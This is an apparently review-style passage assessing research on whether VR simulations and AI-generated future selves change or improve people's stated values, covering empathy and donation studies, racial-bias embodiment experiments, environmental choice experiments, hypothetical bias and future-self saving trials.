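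The VR group's ratings of their attitudes towards homeless people also fell somewhat less over the eight weeks of the first study, from 6.56 to 6.35 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.39 to 6.07 among the readers. This is some evidence that attitudes last, but the difference between the groups is small.

One scene, in which a man on the bus comes unpleasantly close to the participant, may have backfired. In the second study, people in VR rated homeless people as slightly less "evolved" than desktop users did (88 versus 92 on a 100-point scale meant to detect dehumanising views). The difference could be due to chance, but Herrera and colleagues suggest that the man felt more threatening in VR. They also cite an experiment in which participants' attitudes towards people with schizophrenia got worse after a 15-minute simulation of the condition using intrusive sounds.

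### Do people give more?

UNICEF has said its donations increased after it began showing the refugee film *Clouds Over Sidra*. *Virtuell veldedighet* (2019) describes a test of this claim with 100 Norwegian students, who watched either that film or a neutral one, in VR or in 2D. Those who watched the refugee film in VR wanted to donate more than any other group did. Washington State University reports a similar result in *VR can motivate people to donate to refugee crises regardless of politics*. Political conservatives felt far more sympathy for the refugees after watching the film in a headset than on a computer screen, and their greater sympathy was associated with a greater willingness to donate.

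Both studies measured what people said they would give. *The limited benefits of using virtual reality 360° videos to promote empathy* (Martingano, Konrath and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered randomised trial that measured real donations. A VR film about child refugees raised self-reported emotional empathy, but it improved cognitive empathy no more than an audiobook did, and it didn't lead to larger donations.

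Accounts differ on how long the empathy lasted. A poster about the trial, *Virtual Reality Increases Empathy but Not Donations Towards Child Refugees* (2020), reports that it persisted, but Martingano, Henritze and Brown (2021) called the increase temporary in a talk. A summary from Martingano's university, UW-Green Bay, *New research questions the efficacy of virtual reality for philanthropic fundraising*, also says the feelings don't last. The later accounts are probably more reliable.

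Herrera and colleagues also found no effect on donations, but their second study could hardly have detected one because about 70% of participants offered the full $10. Nikolaou's doctoral thesis, *How good is "VR for Good"?* (2022), includes a meta-analysis of VR and social attitudes and describes the overall effect as modest.

A donation is an imperfect measure of what someone values, since it also depends on how much money they have and whether they trust the charity. Still, it is concerning that VR raised stated generosity in some studies but left real giving unchanged in others. These studies had different participants and designs, so the pattern could be a coincidence. But if VR led the same people to promise more without giving more, it would make their stated values a worse guide to their behaviour.

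### Racial bias and the hostile crowd

Embodiment studies have often measured racial bias instead of empathy. They usually use the Implicit Association Test, a sorting task that compares how quickly people pair White and Black faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. Psychologists disagree about how well the scores predict a person's treatment of others.

Peck and colleagues (2013) found that White participants showed less implicit bias after 12 minutes in a Black virtual body. Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, had 90 women follow a virtual Tai Chi teacher, and found that the reduction lasted at least a week. But in an earlier experiment by Groom and colleagues (2009), participants went through a virtual job interview, and those with a Black body showed more bias afterwards.

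Banakou and colleagues suspected that the stress of the interview explained the difference. In their 2020 experiment, 92 White women stood in a virtual street in either a White or a Black body. For three minutes, a crowd of about 80 White pedestrians walked past. Depending on the participant's group, they smiled and nodded, took no notice, or glared at her and changed direction to avoid her.

Bias was scored from −2 to 2 and adjusted for each woman's earlier score. Among women in a Black body, it was 0.20 below the average of all the groups when the crowd was friendly, 0.09 below when the crowd was neutral, and 0.11 above when the crowd was hostile. Women in a White body with a neutral crowd also scored 0.11 above the average. The hostile crowd therefore seems to have removed the benefit of the Black body without making women more biased than they would have been in a White one. Only the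 job interview suggests a reversal of the effect. Each group had just 15 or 16 women, so these estimates are very uncertain.

A later experiment, *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment*, used a neutral setting with no social context and again found that bias fell. The benefit therefore looks fairly repeatable when nothing unpleasant happens. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use embodiment to teach people about discrimination, because the glaring crowd arguably simulates discrimination more truthfully. Banakou and colleagues argue that negative feelings stop people from forming new positive associations with the group.

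Embodiment had almost no effect on the women's answers to direct questions. On a questionnaire about attitudes towards Black people, scored from 19 to 95, with higher scores meaning less bias, they averaged 86.2 before the session and 85.0 after it. Their high starting score left little room to improve. But value elicitation relies on deliberate answers, and a change in reaction times is weak evidence about those.

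### Bloom's objection

Even if VR did reliably increase empathy, the psychologist Paul Bloom would not count this as a clear improvement. In his book *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out people who are nearby, visible, appealing or similar to us and misses everyone else. Empathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, because we can't feel a thousand times more for a thousand children than for one. Bloom instead recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare and reasoning about how to improve it, without having to share their feelings.

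One of his examples is an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, in which participants heard about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who had imagined how she felt were more willing to move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim whose feelings they had not considered.

The empathy VR produces can also be this narrow. In *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018), 180 participants played economic games with a partner who was supposedly another student. Some had first experienced a day in the partner's life in VR, some a day in a different person's life, and some a neutral activity. Only those who had experienced the partner's day became more inclined to take the partner's perspective. So Bloom's worry about narrowness may apply to cognitive as well as emotional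 empathy.

In other experiments, empathy sometimes spread beyond its original target. Batson and colleagues found that people who took the perspective of one member of a stigmatised group, such as someone with AIDS, reported better attitudes towards the whole group. Mado, Herrera and colleagues (2021) found that a VR experience about ocean acidification increased empathy for homeless people, but an experience of homelessness didn't increase empathy for the ocean.

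The psychologist Jamil Zaki, who worked on both the Herrera and the van Loon experiments, replies to critics like Bloom that empathy is partly under our control, so people can learn to extend it beyond those who attract it first. This is a good reply for everyday life, but it helps less with a 20-minute simulation, where the designer decides whom the participant meets. For example, *The limits of humanisation* argues that the film *Clouds Over Sidra* presents an "ideal" figure of the refugee. A viewer may come away caring more about children like Sidra but no more about a single man of thirty in the same camp.

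A stronger reply is that answers on paper are biased too. Someone answering a question about refugees or benefit claimants may give them less weight than she gives people like herself, and empathy for one of them could partly make up for that. This seems right for groups that people tend to neglect, but it doesn't show that empathy will correct the bias by the right amount.

For questions about AI, the main risk is that respondents will give too much weight to whichever group the simulation shows. Suppose an AI-run housing office finds homes for 9,900 of its 10,000 applicants months sooner than human clerks did, and wrongly refuses the other 100. A respondent who lives through one of the wrongful refusals will probably weigh those 100 people heavily. The designer could add a scene about a family that moves in early, but then the simulation would show one case from each group, as if the two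 were the same size, and it might leave out the clerks who lost their jobs. The respondent would still need the numbers. There is some reason to think she would take them into account, because people signed the petition in Herrera's study after reading only facts and statistics.

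## Does showing people what they are valuing make their answers more accurate?

Most studies of moral choice and empathy can show that a simulation changed people's answers, but not whether the new answers were better. Economists have come closer to testing this in studies that ask people to value things without a market price, such as a nature reserve or a street with more trees. In contingent valuation, respondents say what a change would be worth to them. In a choice experiment, they choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, including cost, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to them. Both methods produce some odd answers, so economists have standards for judging the results. Several teams have used these standards to compare VR with text, pictures or video.

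### Four standards for a stated value

- Agreement with binding choices: researchers ask some people what they would buy and make others pay for what they choose. The gap between the two groups measures hypothetical bias, which usually takes the form of overstatement.
- Sensitivity to scope: people who want to protect a forest should offer more to protect half of it than to protect a fifth.
- Symmetry between gains and losses: what people would pay to gain a hectare of nature reserve should be close to the compensation they would want for losing one, at least when the sums are small compared with their income. In practice they usually want much more.
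- Consistency: someone who answers the same question a week later should give much the same answer, and her choices should follow a stable pattern.

Only the first standard compares an answer with something outside the survey. The other three check whether a person's answers fit together, so someone could meet all three and still say she would pay five times what she really would. Failing them isn't always a mistake, because she may sincerely think losing an old habitat does more harm than gaining a new one of the same size does good.

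### What "less random" means

To measure how stable the pattern of choices is, researchers usually use the logit formula. It gives the probability that someone picks option A over option B:

P(A) = e^(λV_A) / (e^(λV_A) + e^(λV_B))

V_A and V_B are the values the respondent places on the two options, which the researcher estimates from features such as the number of trees and the cost. The scale parameter, λ, measures how closely her choices follow those values. Suppose a street with trees is worth 2 to her and a bare street is worth 1. If λ is 0, she picks the street with trees half the time. If λ is 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if λ is 3, 95%. The random part of her choices has a variance of π²/(6λ²), so doubling λ cuts that variance to a quarter.

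A higher λ makes the estimates more precise but doesn't make them accurate. If a council's simulation shows trees twice as tall as the ones the council can afford, people who see it might choose the trees almost every time and feel sure of their choice, but they would be valuing a street that won't be built. People who only read "more trees" would each imagine something different, so their choices would vary more, but their average valuation might be closer to what the real street is worth to them.

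Choices alone also can't separate λ from the values, because the formula always multiplies the two, so doubling λ has the same effect on choices as doubling every value. Researchers get round this by setting λ to 1 for one group and estimating it for the others, assuming that all the groups have the same tastes. That assumption fails if a headset changes what people want.

### A stretch of coast in hectares and from the air

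Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, suspected that people give odd answers when they can't picture what the numbers mean. A respondent knows that 149 hectares is more than 93, but may not know whether the difference is large. The researchers asked 288 students about 274 hectares of the Norfolk coast in England. About a third was freshwater nature reserve, a tenth was mudflats that flood at high tide, and the rest was farmland. In each of 16 choices, a student could keep the coast as it was or accept a different mix of land along with a higher water bill.

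Bateman and colleagues showed one group the areas as figures in hectares, showed a second group a flight over a computer model of the coast, and gave a third group both. They called the flight VR, but it followed a fixed path and played on an ordinary monitor. Mokas, Lizin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can immersive virtual reality increase respondents' certainty in discrete choice experiments?* that researchers would now call it a computer-generated video.

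| What students saw | Value of gaining a hectare of reserve | Value of losing one | Gap | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | £0.22 | £0.93 | £0.71 | 4.2 |
| Flight | £0.15 | £0.49 | £0.35 | 3.4 |
| Both | £0.14 | £0.53 | £0.39 | 3.7 |

The gap between the values students placed on gains and losses was about half as large among those who saw the flight, and chance would rarely produce such a difference. But the ratio changed much less. Students who saw only numbers valued a loss about four times as highly as a gain, and those who saw the flight valued it more than three times as highly. These ratios are uncertain because the estimates for gains are imprecise.

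The flight also seems to have made choices less random. The error variance was 1.94 with numbers alone, 1.46 with the flight alone and 1.20 with both, which suggests that people learned something from the numbers that the flight didn't show.

Bateman and colleagues think that people who can't judge the size of a loss overvalue it out of caution, and that the flight let them see that the loss was modest. This is plausible, but a view from the air also leaves things out. The students disliked having more mudflats, although the researchers note that mudflats are valuable habitat for creatures that most people don't know or care about. Nobody can see those creatures from the air. Similarly, a respondent touring an AI-run housing office would notice how long the queue is but not how long the office keeps her data.

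### Certainty and repetition

Mokas and colleagues compared text, video and a headset in one experiment. They invited 180 people to a Belgian university and randomly assigned 60 to each format. Everyone made 12 choices about planting trees and shrubs in a typical Flemish street, paid for by a monthly tax, and rated their certainty about each choice from 1 to 10. The text group read a table of features, the video group watched 18-second clips, and the headset group could move around the virtual street.

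People in headsets were on average 0.35 points more certain than people who read text, a barely statistically significant difference. The video group fell in between and didn't differ clearly from either.

λ was 1.01 for video and 1.32 for the headset, with text set to 1. Mokas and colleagues take this as evidence that both visual formats made choices less random. But their test seems to compare each figure with 0 rather than with 1, the value for text. The implied standard errors are about 0.16 and 0.25, so neither figure is clearly different from 1. They also found that tastes differed between the three groups, which makes any comparison of λ unreliable. One earlier experiment they cite found that pictures made choices less random than text did, but another found the opposite.

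A simpler way to test consistency is to ask the same people twice. Birenboim, Dijst and colleagues (2019) did this in *The utilization of immersive virtual environments for the investigation of environmental preferences*. Dutch participants wore a headset and rode a stationary bicycle through virtual streets that differed in greenery, traffic and the width of the cycle path. After each ride, while still wearing the headset, they rated how attractive, safe and enjoyable it was. At the end, they ranked the streets on a laptop, with still images to remind them. They repeated the whole procedure a week later.

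The ratings people gave inside the headset agreed poorly from one week to the next, but their evaluations afterwards were satisfactorily consistent. Participants felt more present than a control group who saw still images, so a strong sense of presence didn't guarantee stable answers. Birenboim and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar equipment distracted people in the first week. If so, more practice might solve the problem.

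The later rankings may have been stable simply because they reflected people's general beliefs, which Birenboim and colleagues assume are the main basis for answers to questionnaires of this kind. Someone who believes that green streets are nicer will rank them first every week, whatever she felt on the bicycle. It still seems wise to ask people again after they take the headset off, particularly since some of the people who pushed the virtual man in Terbeck and colleagues' footbridge experiment regretted it within minutes.

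### Yogurt that people had to buy

None of these experiments compared answers with what people do when the choice is real. *On the Use of Virtual Reality in Mitigating Hypothetical Bias* (Fang, Nayga and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison with 256 students at an American university, who chose between original strawberry yogurt, light strawberry yogurt and neither, at prices from $1.65 to $4.50 for a four-pack.

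The researchers randomly assigned the students to five groups of about fifty. Three groups made hypothetical choices, one using text, one using pictures and one using a virtual grocery shop where they pushed a trolley past other shoppers to the fridge. The other two groups made binding choices, one using text and one using the virtual shop. Each student in those two groups made four choices. The researchers then picked one at random, and if the student had chosen a yogurt that time, they had to buy it at the stated price.

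When choices were binding, students in the virtual shop valued the yogurts about as highly as those who read text, so the headset didn't by itself make yogurt more appealing. The binding text group valued the original yogurt at $2.59 and the light one at $3.01. All three hypothetical groups named higher values:

| Format of the hypothetical choice | Overstatement, original yogurt | Overstatement, light yogurt |
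|---|---|---|
| Text | $1.02 (39%) | $0.81 (27%) |
| Pictures | $0.82 (32%) | $1.38 (46%) |
| VR | $0.76 (29%) | $0.76 (25%) |

Fang and colleagues report that hypothetical bias was smallest in VR for both yogurts, but not significantly smaller than with text or pictures. Tests on the prices their model predicts for each student do favour VR, but those tests treat predictions as observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

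Fang and colleagues also conclude that VR significantly reduced the bias among students who didn't feel much discomfort. This analysis left out 30 of the 51 students in the hypothetical VR group because their symptoms had got worse during the session. Without them, the overstatement for the original yogurt fell only slightly, from $0.76 to $0.63, and was no longer significantly different from zero largely because the group was so much smaller. The overstatement for the light yogurt rose slightly to $0.84 and stayed significant.

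A gap that can't be distinguished from zero may still be no smaller than the gap in another group. The researchers also kept the students who felt worse in the text and picture groups, so the comparison was no longer fully random. The result is promising at best, and the method has a practical problem because it makes more than half of its users feel worse.

Other research on shopping has mixed results. *Landscape presentation formats influence consumer's preferences for origin and botanical variety* (Uldemolins, Maza and de-Magistris, 2025) cites a study in which VR reproduced people's real shopping behaviour better than pictures did. But Domurat's review *Decision Making in Virtual Reality* describes an experiment in which shoppers using a headset were less sensitive to price than shoppers using a desktop screen. Lower price sensitivity could make hypothetical bias worse.

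### A fifth or half of the Amazon

Researchers have several explanations for why people offer similar sums for very different amounts of a good. One is that people enjoy giving regardless of what it achieves. Another is that they picture the same patch of forest whether the question is about a fifth of the Amazon or half of it. A simulation could plausibly help with the second problem but not the first.

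*Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 246 participants, most of them students, at a London university. All saw the same nine minutes of rainforest, including a sloth climbing a tree, a river journey and scenes of logging. Chung randomly assigned 129 to wear a headset in a hot, humid room that smelled of wet soil, and 117 to watch a recording on a tablet. Both versions ended with a satellite view that zoomed to show two conservation programmes, one protecting 20% of the forest and the other 50%.

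Participants then said how much they would give to each programme. Half answered hypothetically. For the other half, Chung picked one of each person's two answers at random, and they had to donate that amount of their own money to the conservation charity WWF. Across both halves, people offered an average of £7.20 for the smaller programme and £12.76 for the larger one after VR, and £6.27 and £10.49 after the video.

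Chung summarises these answers as a scope elasticity, the percentage change in stated value divided by the percentage change in area, with both percentages measured relative to the midpoint. In VR, Chung's statistical model estimates the extra value of the larger programme at £5.01, which is 50.4% of the average value of £9.94. The area rises by 30 percentage points, which is 85.7% of the midpoint of 35. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of 0.588 for VR, compared with 0.576 for video.

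An elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion to area, and 0 means that area makes no difference. If the elasticity is 0.588 at every size, 2.5 times the area has about 1.7 times the value. Someone who would give £10 to protect 20% of the forest would then give about £17 to protect 50%, compared with £25 if she valued every hectare equally. Nobody knows whether £17 is too little, because the first fifth of the forest may matter more to her than later parts. Chung notes that earlier surveys found elasticities from 0.15 to 0.88, but that range only shows what other respondents said.

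The comparison between VR and video is more informative, and it shows no sign that immersion improves scope sensitivity. After the video, people offered about £4.15 extra for the larger programme. After VR, the extra amount was £0.87 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −£1.65 to £3.38. Chung calls the two formats equivalent, but the interval is too wide to support that because it includes differences that are large relative to £4.15.

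Chung also writes that visual technologies can overcome scope insensitivity. The experiment can't establish this, because nobody valued the forest from text alone. The test was also fairly easy, because each participant saw and priced both areas, which made it obvious that the larger one should be priced higher. In a harder test, separate groups each value one area, and a review that Chung cites found that 27 of 59 studies failed it. Chung also describes an experiment on coastal erosion in New Zealand that did include a comparison group, which was given text and still images. Video made people slightly more sensitive to how much of the dunes a programme restored, but not to the length of a seawall, perhaps because the dunes changed more visibly.

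Within the VR group, people who felt more present distinguished more between the two areas. Chung's model predicts that those who felt most present would offer £7.14 extra for the larger programme, and those who felt least present would offer nothing extra. The extra amount fell with discomfort, from £6.76 among people who felt none to £1.73 among those who felt the most. These are only correlations, and people who care about forests may also become more absorbed in a film about one. The headset raised presence by about 1.5 points, so if presence caused the difference, VR should have added roughly £1.50. The observed increase of £0.87 is compatible with both that effect and no effect.

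The binding donations were far lower than the hypothetical ones. After VR, people offered £12.00 for the smaller programme when the question was hypothetical and £2.33 when they had to pay, a ratio of about 5.2. The ratio after the video was 4.6. For the larger programme, the ratios were 5.3 after VR and 4.9 after the video. Chung suggests that immersion might make hypothetical bias worse, while Fang and colleagues suggest the opposite. Neither experiment gives good grounds for expecting a difference in either direction.

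The participants who answered hypothetically were about as sensitive to scope as those who paid, with elasticities of 0.616 and 0.584 in VR. So people can respond sensibly to the size of a programme and still say they would give about five times what they actually would. This happened even though Chung had warned all the participants about overstating.

van Eggermond, Mavros and Erath (2024), in *Virtual reality and choice modelling*, suggest building a choice experiment as a game, so that researchers can infer trade-offs from how people play. This might reveal preferences that people can't put into words, but it wouldn't remove hypothetical bias unless the players had something real to lose.

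### Seeing the good or being surrounded by it

Any benefit from these simulations seems to come mostly from seeing the good in any visual format. Students saw the Norfolk coast on an ordinary monitor, and there is no clear evidence that a headset improved on video for the Amazon. Mokas and colleagues' experiment is the most useful because it included all three formats. The table gives the monthly amount people would pay for each feature, compared with a street that has a few low-canopy trees, few planters and greenery on one side.

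| Feature | Text | Video | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many high-canopy trees | €3.70 | €6.55 | €9.90 |
| Few high-canopy trees | €2.64 | €7.07 | €7.39 |
| Many low-canopy trees | €10.69 | €6.51 | €5.57 |
| Many planters | €1.38 | €3.25 | €3.35 |
| Greenery on both sides | €12.70 | €11.45 | €15.87 |

For three of the features, most of the change came between text and video. The main exception is many high-canopy trees, whose value rose from text to video and then by about the same amount from video to headset. A monitor may not convey well what it is like to stand under large trees. The values for greenery on both sides were too uncertain to show whether they differed between formats.

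We can't tell which column is closest to the truth. Readers much preferred many low-canopy trees to many high-canopy ones, people who watched the video valued them about equally, and people in headsets preferred the high-canopy trees. Mokas and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences may depend on how nice the designer makes the trees look. A researcher could check which column is closest by asking people who already live on streets with each kind of tree.

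When a question has a right answer, even a simple visual aid can make people more accurate. Bateman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to pick the best health insurance plan from a set of ratings chose an inferior one 45% of the time. The error rate fell to 16% when the researchers added visual information.

A vivid presentation can change what people would pay for a good without showing them the good itself. Uldemolins and colleagues showed some participants the Spanish hills where beekeepers produce honey, using pictures, ordinary video or a 360-degree video in a headset, then asked them to choose between jars. The scenery changed what people said they would pay for honey from different places, and the differences were most pronounced with the headset. The researchers suggest that producers could use VR to increase what customers are willing to pay. The landscape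 may be a fair reason to prefer local honey, but the honey was the same whether or not people had seen the scenery.

*Beyond Surveys* (Koundouri, Daglis and colleagues, 2026) used a choice experiment to ask Athens residents about biodiversity, heatwaves, and noise and pollution from traffic. VR changed their preferences for measures against traffic, which the researchers see as a reason to use VR in urban planning. They may be right, since noise is easier to judge by hearing it than by reading about it. But the change doesn't show whether residents undervalued quiet streets before the simulation or overvalued them afterwards.

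Domurat sensibly proposes using immersion when a decision depends on physical space, on the body or viewpoint a person acts from, on emotions that belong to the situation, or on other people being there. If only the options and their outcomes matter, an ordinary question is enough. By this rule, a headset might help people decide how wide a cycle path should be but add little to a question about how much forest to protect.

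A simulation might also help a respondent understand what it is like to appeal a refusal from an AI-run housing office when there is nobody to talk to. But researchers couldn't check her answers the way Fang and colleagues checked answers about yogurt, because they can't make her live in such a society.

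## Does meeting a simulated future self change long-term choices?

For about fifteen years, psychologists have shown people older versions of themselves, at first as aged faces in a virtual mirror and more recently as AI-generated characters that answer questions. Most of these researchers were trying to get people to save more or plan better, not to find out what they value. But many questions about AI also involve weighing convenience now against consequences decades away, and an older self is an obvious character to include in a simulation of those decades.

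### Why an older face might matter

Future self-continuity is the connection a person feels between who she is now and who she will be later. Psychologists usually measure three parts of it: how clearly she can picture her future self, how close she feels to it, and how positively she feels about it. The idea owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit. He described a boy who starts smoking even though he knows he may suffer for it fifty years later. In Parfit's view, the boy doesn't identify with the man he will become and treats him rather like another person.

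Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues (2011) argue in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* that if someone's future self feels like a stranger, saving for retirement is like giving money to a stranger. They cite earlier findings that people who feel closer to their future selves own more financial assets, but this could be because having savings makes old age more pleasant to picture.

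Hershfield and colleagues think that seeing a computer-generated picture of one's older self does more than imagining it, because people may rarely try to imagine it or may not think as far ahead as retirement, and because what they imagine is vaguer than a picture. They also suggest that people may see a computer's forecast as more authoritative than their own imagination. If so, part of the effect depends on unwarranted trust, since the software predicts wrinkles but not how the person will live.

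### Saving for an aged face

Hershfield and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, students wearing headsets looked into a virtual mirror and saw either their present face or the face they might have at 70. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among a retirement fund, a checking account, a gift and a lavish party. In the second, everyone saw an aged face, either their own or someone else's.

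In the other two experiments, people used a slider on a web page to choose how much of their pay to save. The page showed a picture of their present or older face and how each setting would affect their income now and in retirement.

The p-value in the table is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Experiment | People | Saw their older self | Comparison group | Two-sided p-value |
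|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR mirror | 50 | $172 to retirement | $80 | 0.07 |
| VR mirror, own or another's aged face | 21 | More patient across three tasks | Less patient | 0.056 |
| Slider, changing expressions | 42 | 6.76% of pay saved | 5.20% | 0.023 |
| Slider, neutral expressions | 40 | 6.17% of pay saved | 4.41% | 0.029 |

All four results are in the same direction, but neither VR experiment reaches the usual two-sided threshold for statistical significance. Hershfield and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.035 for the first. The two significant results came from experiments that used pictures on an ordinary screen. Only one task involved real money, a set of choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one within weeks. Britain's Money and Pensions Service (MaPS) describes the samples as very small and the evidence as preliminary.

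In the third experiment, Hershfield and colleagues also used the faces' expressions as a nudge. The older face smiled as people saved more and frowned as they saved less, while the present face did the reverse. The researchers removed the nudge in the fourth experiment, and the gap between the groups remained. Both groups could see the same income figures, so the older face probably changed how much weight people gave to retirement rather than what they knew about it.

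Later tests used more varied participants. *Connecting to Your Future Self* (Sims, Bailenson and Carstensen, 2015) found that community college students who saw an aged avatar put more into savings in hypothetical scenarios. In *The future is now*, Sims, Raposo and colleagues randomly assigned 106 students on a compulsory college-planning course to see an aged or a same-aged avatar. Those who saw the aged avatar answered more questions correctly on a financial literacy test, chose "don't know" less often, and were interested in workshops on investing and retirement. These results are useful for a college, but financial knowledge and interest are not the same as saving.

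Much better evidence about real saving comes from Mexico. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with all 48,853 clients of a pension fund who used a particular banking app. Over a month, half received invitations to take a selfie and see themselves about 20 years older, and the other half received ordinary reminders to save. The two groups did not differ significantly on either of the main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, which were signing up for regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution.

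They then looked separately at one-time contributions, which 1.7% of the selfie group (412 people) and 1.5% of the reminder group (355 people) made. Robalino and colleagues correctly call this a 16% increase, but the difference is only 57 people. Even if all 57 were among the 6,843 who took a selfie, fewer than one in a hundred of those who took one contributed because of the picture. The method was very cheap, so a pension fund might still want to use it. Robalino and colleagues add that it may have worked simply by drawing attention to the decision.

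Seeing their own aged face can also put people off. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, found that Hong Kong workers who saw aged photos of themselves felt more negative about their future selves than those who saw current photos. These negative feelings were associated with feeling less close to their future selves, whereas the theory depends on people feeling closer.

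### Three weeks with a future self

Most of these studies gave people one short look at an older face. van Gelder (2026), in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, reports a three-week randomised trial that followed people for six months. The participants were 321 first-year students at a Dutch university, 89% of them women. All set goals for the coming year, month and week. A third did only this. Another third also spent about five minutes a day on a phone app in which a version of themselves ten years older sent messages and set exercises.

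The last third of the students had three half-hour VR sessions. Each student sat at a virtual table opposite her future self and read questions aloud from cards. She then pulled the lever of a time machine and moved into the older body, where she heard her questions played back and answered them. A second trip returned her to her present body, where she listened to the answers. A robot controlled by a researcher guided the conversation, but the student supplied what her future self said.

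At first, students who used either version pictured their future selves more clearly than the group that only set goals (by 0.49 standard deviations with the app and 0.35 in VR). They also felt closer to their future selves (0.43 with both) and more positive about them (0.44 with both). The positive feelings lasted, but over the next six months clarity fell by 0.36 with the app and 0.23 in VR, and closeness fell by 0.36 and 0.32. These declines erased between two-thirds and five-sixths of the initial gains, though van Gelder calls them small.

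Future orientation, meaning how much people think about and plan for the future, dipped during the three weeks among students who only set goals and stayed level in the other two groups. By six months, the goal-only group had recovered and all three groups were similar. The students' impulsiveness, grades and self-defeating behaviour, such as missing classes, didn't change.

The one large effect was on weekly goals. VR users' ratings of their progress rose by 0.88 standard deviations relative to the goal-setting group, while the app made no difference. But a researcher met the VR users every week and helped them set specific, attainable goals. That help would probably lead people to meet more of their goals even without a headset. Van Gelder acknowledges this and says the result should be treated only as a hypothesis. The gain didn't carry over to monthly goals.

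First-year students may have had little room to improve, and van Gelder cites an earlier study in which convicted offenders reported less self-defeating behaviour after meeting their future selves in VR. The student trial is still the longest and most careful of these, and it suggests that people can feel closer to their future selves for a few weeks without behaving much differently. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) notes that researchers have also tested AI-made future selves mostly for short-term or one-off effects, so it is unclear whether those effects last any longer.

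It also isn't clear that people need to see their future self. In *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025), 92 people talked for seven minutes with either a neutral chatbot or an AI-generated future self, presented as text, a voice or a talking face. All three future selves raised future self-continuity more than the neutral chatbot did, with no significant difference between them. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The format did seem to affect what people talked about. Careers took up about half of the text conversations, while people who heard a voice or saw a face reflected more on life in general. If researchers use these conversations to learn about people's values, the format will probably influence which values come up.

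Asking people to imagine their future costs even less. *It will be worth it, in the end* reviews evidence that people make more far-sighted choices after imagining events in their own future, including one study in which they bought or ate fewer calories in a food court. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* points out that such exercises depend on how well and how willingly a person imagines. A picture may be most helpful to people who find imagining hard.

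### Older selves who took different paths

In the saving experiments, the researchers knew which way they wanted people to move. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, chose decisions with no agreed right answer. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, and the experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant named an important decision for the coming year that they were unsure about, gave two options, A and B, and said which they were leaning towards. One was choosing between law school and starting a family.
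2. They described the career, family, finances and way of life they hoped to have in 30 years.
3. They supplied a photo and a voice recording, which software turned into a talking portrait 30 years older with a copy of their voice.
4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote memories for an older self who had taken a given path.
5. Participants talked aloud with one or more of these older selves for at least seven minutes.
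6. They said again which option they preferred.

The researchers randomly assigned people to meet an older self who had chosen A, one who had chosen B, both, or both plus a third who had taken a path the system proposed. For example, someone who was torn between becoming a doctor and an engineer and had mentioned a love of teaching might meet a third self who was a professor of bioengineering. A control group met no older self and instead thought about the decision as they usually would, then clicked a button when they were ready to go on. Each group had 37 to 40 people.

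| Older selves met | Change in preference | Share who changed | Share in control group | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | To A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | To B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | Either way | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and a new option | To the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

In their abstract, Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that meeting a single older self "significantly increased" shifts towards the option it represented. Neither test supports this, and in the results section they call both effects only marginally significant. Even that seems too strong. The percentages for option A correspond to seven people out of 38 and three out of 37. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on those counts, the kind of test the researchers say they used, gives a p-value of about 0.3. For option B, they give the control figure as 5.3% in one place and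 2.7% in another. Only 2.7% fits their total of 10.8%, and it gives a p-value of about 0.11.

The other two results are firmer. Their p-values match one-sided tests, but two-sided tests still give about 0.03 for each.

The experiment is weak evidence that a one-sided simulation, meaning one that shows a single option, pushes people towards that option. About 21% of those who met both older selves moved to A, slightly more than among those who met only the A self, and 13% moved to B, slightly fewer than among those who met only the B self. So hearing the other side didn't noticeably reduce movement towards either option. Each older self may have been persuasive independently of the other, or seven minutes of talking about a decision may unsettle people whoever they talk to. The researchers could have tested the second explanation by giving the control group a neutral chatbot, as Albrecht and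 colleagues did.

The result for the new option is hard to interpret because the control group never heard the system's suggestion. Some people would have liked the idea of teaching bioengineering even if a friend had suggested it. To find out what the older self added, the researchers would need another group that read the same suggestion in a sentence.

### Did anyone choose better?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured people's preferences straight after the conversation, so we don't know what participants did later. The new preferences may not have been firm, because people who switched reported weaker intentions to follow through. The researchers suggest that these people had recognised a better option but not yet committed to it, but they may equally have become less sure in general.

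The conversations didn't leave people surer of their decisions than thinking alone did. Decisional conflict, which includes feeling uninformed, unsure or unclear about one's values, fell significantly among those who met only the B self, but the changes didn't differ significantly between the groups. Changes in future self-continuity, the sense of connection to one's future self, didn't differ significantly either, and it rose from 3.80 to 4.16 even in the control group. So if the older selves changed decisions, they probably didn't do it by making people feel closer to their future, which is how the theory says they should work. Participants said they valued the older self's reasoning and sense of purpose more than its realistic looks, which suggests that much of any effect came from its arguments.

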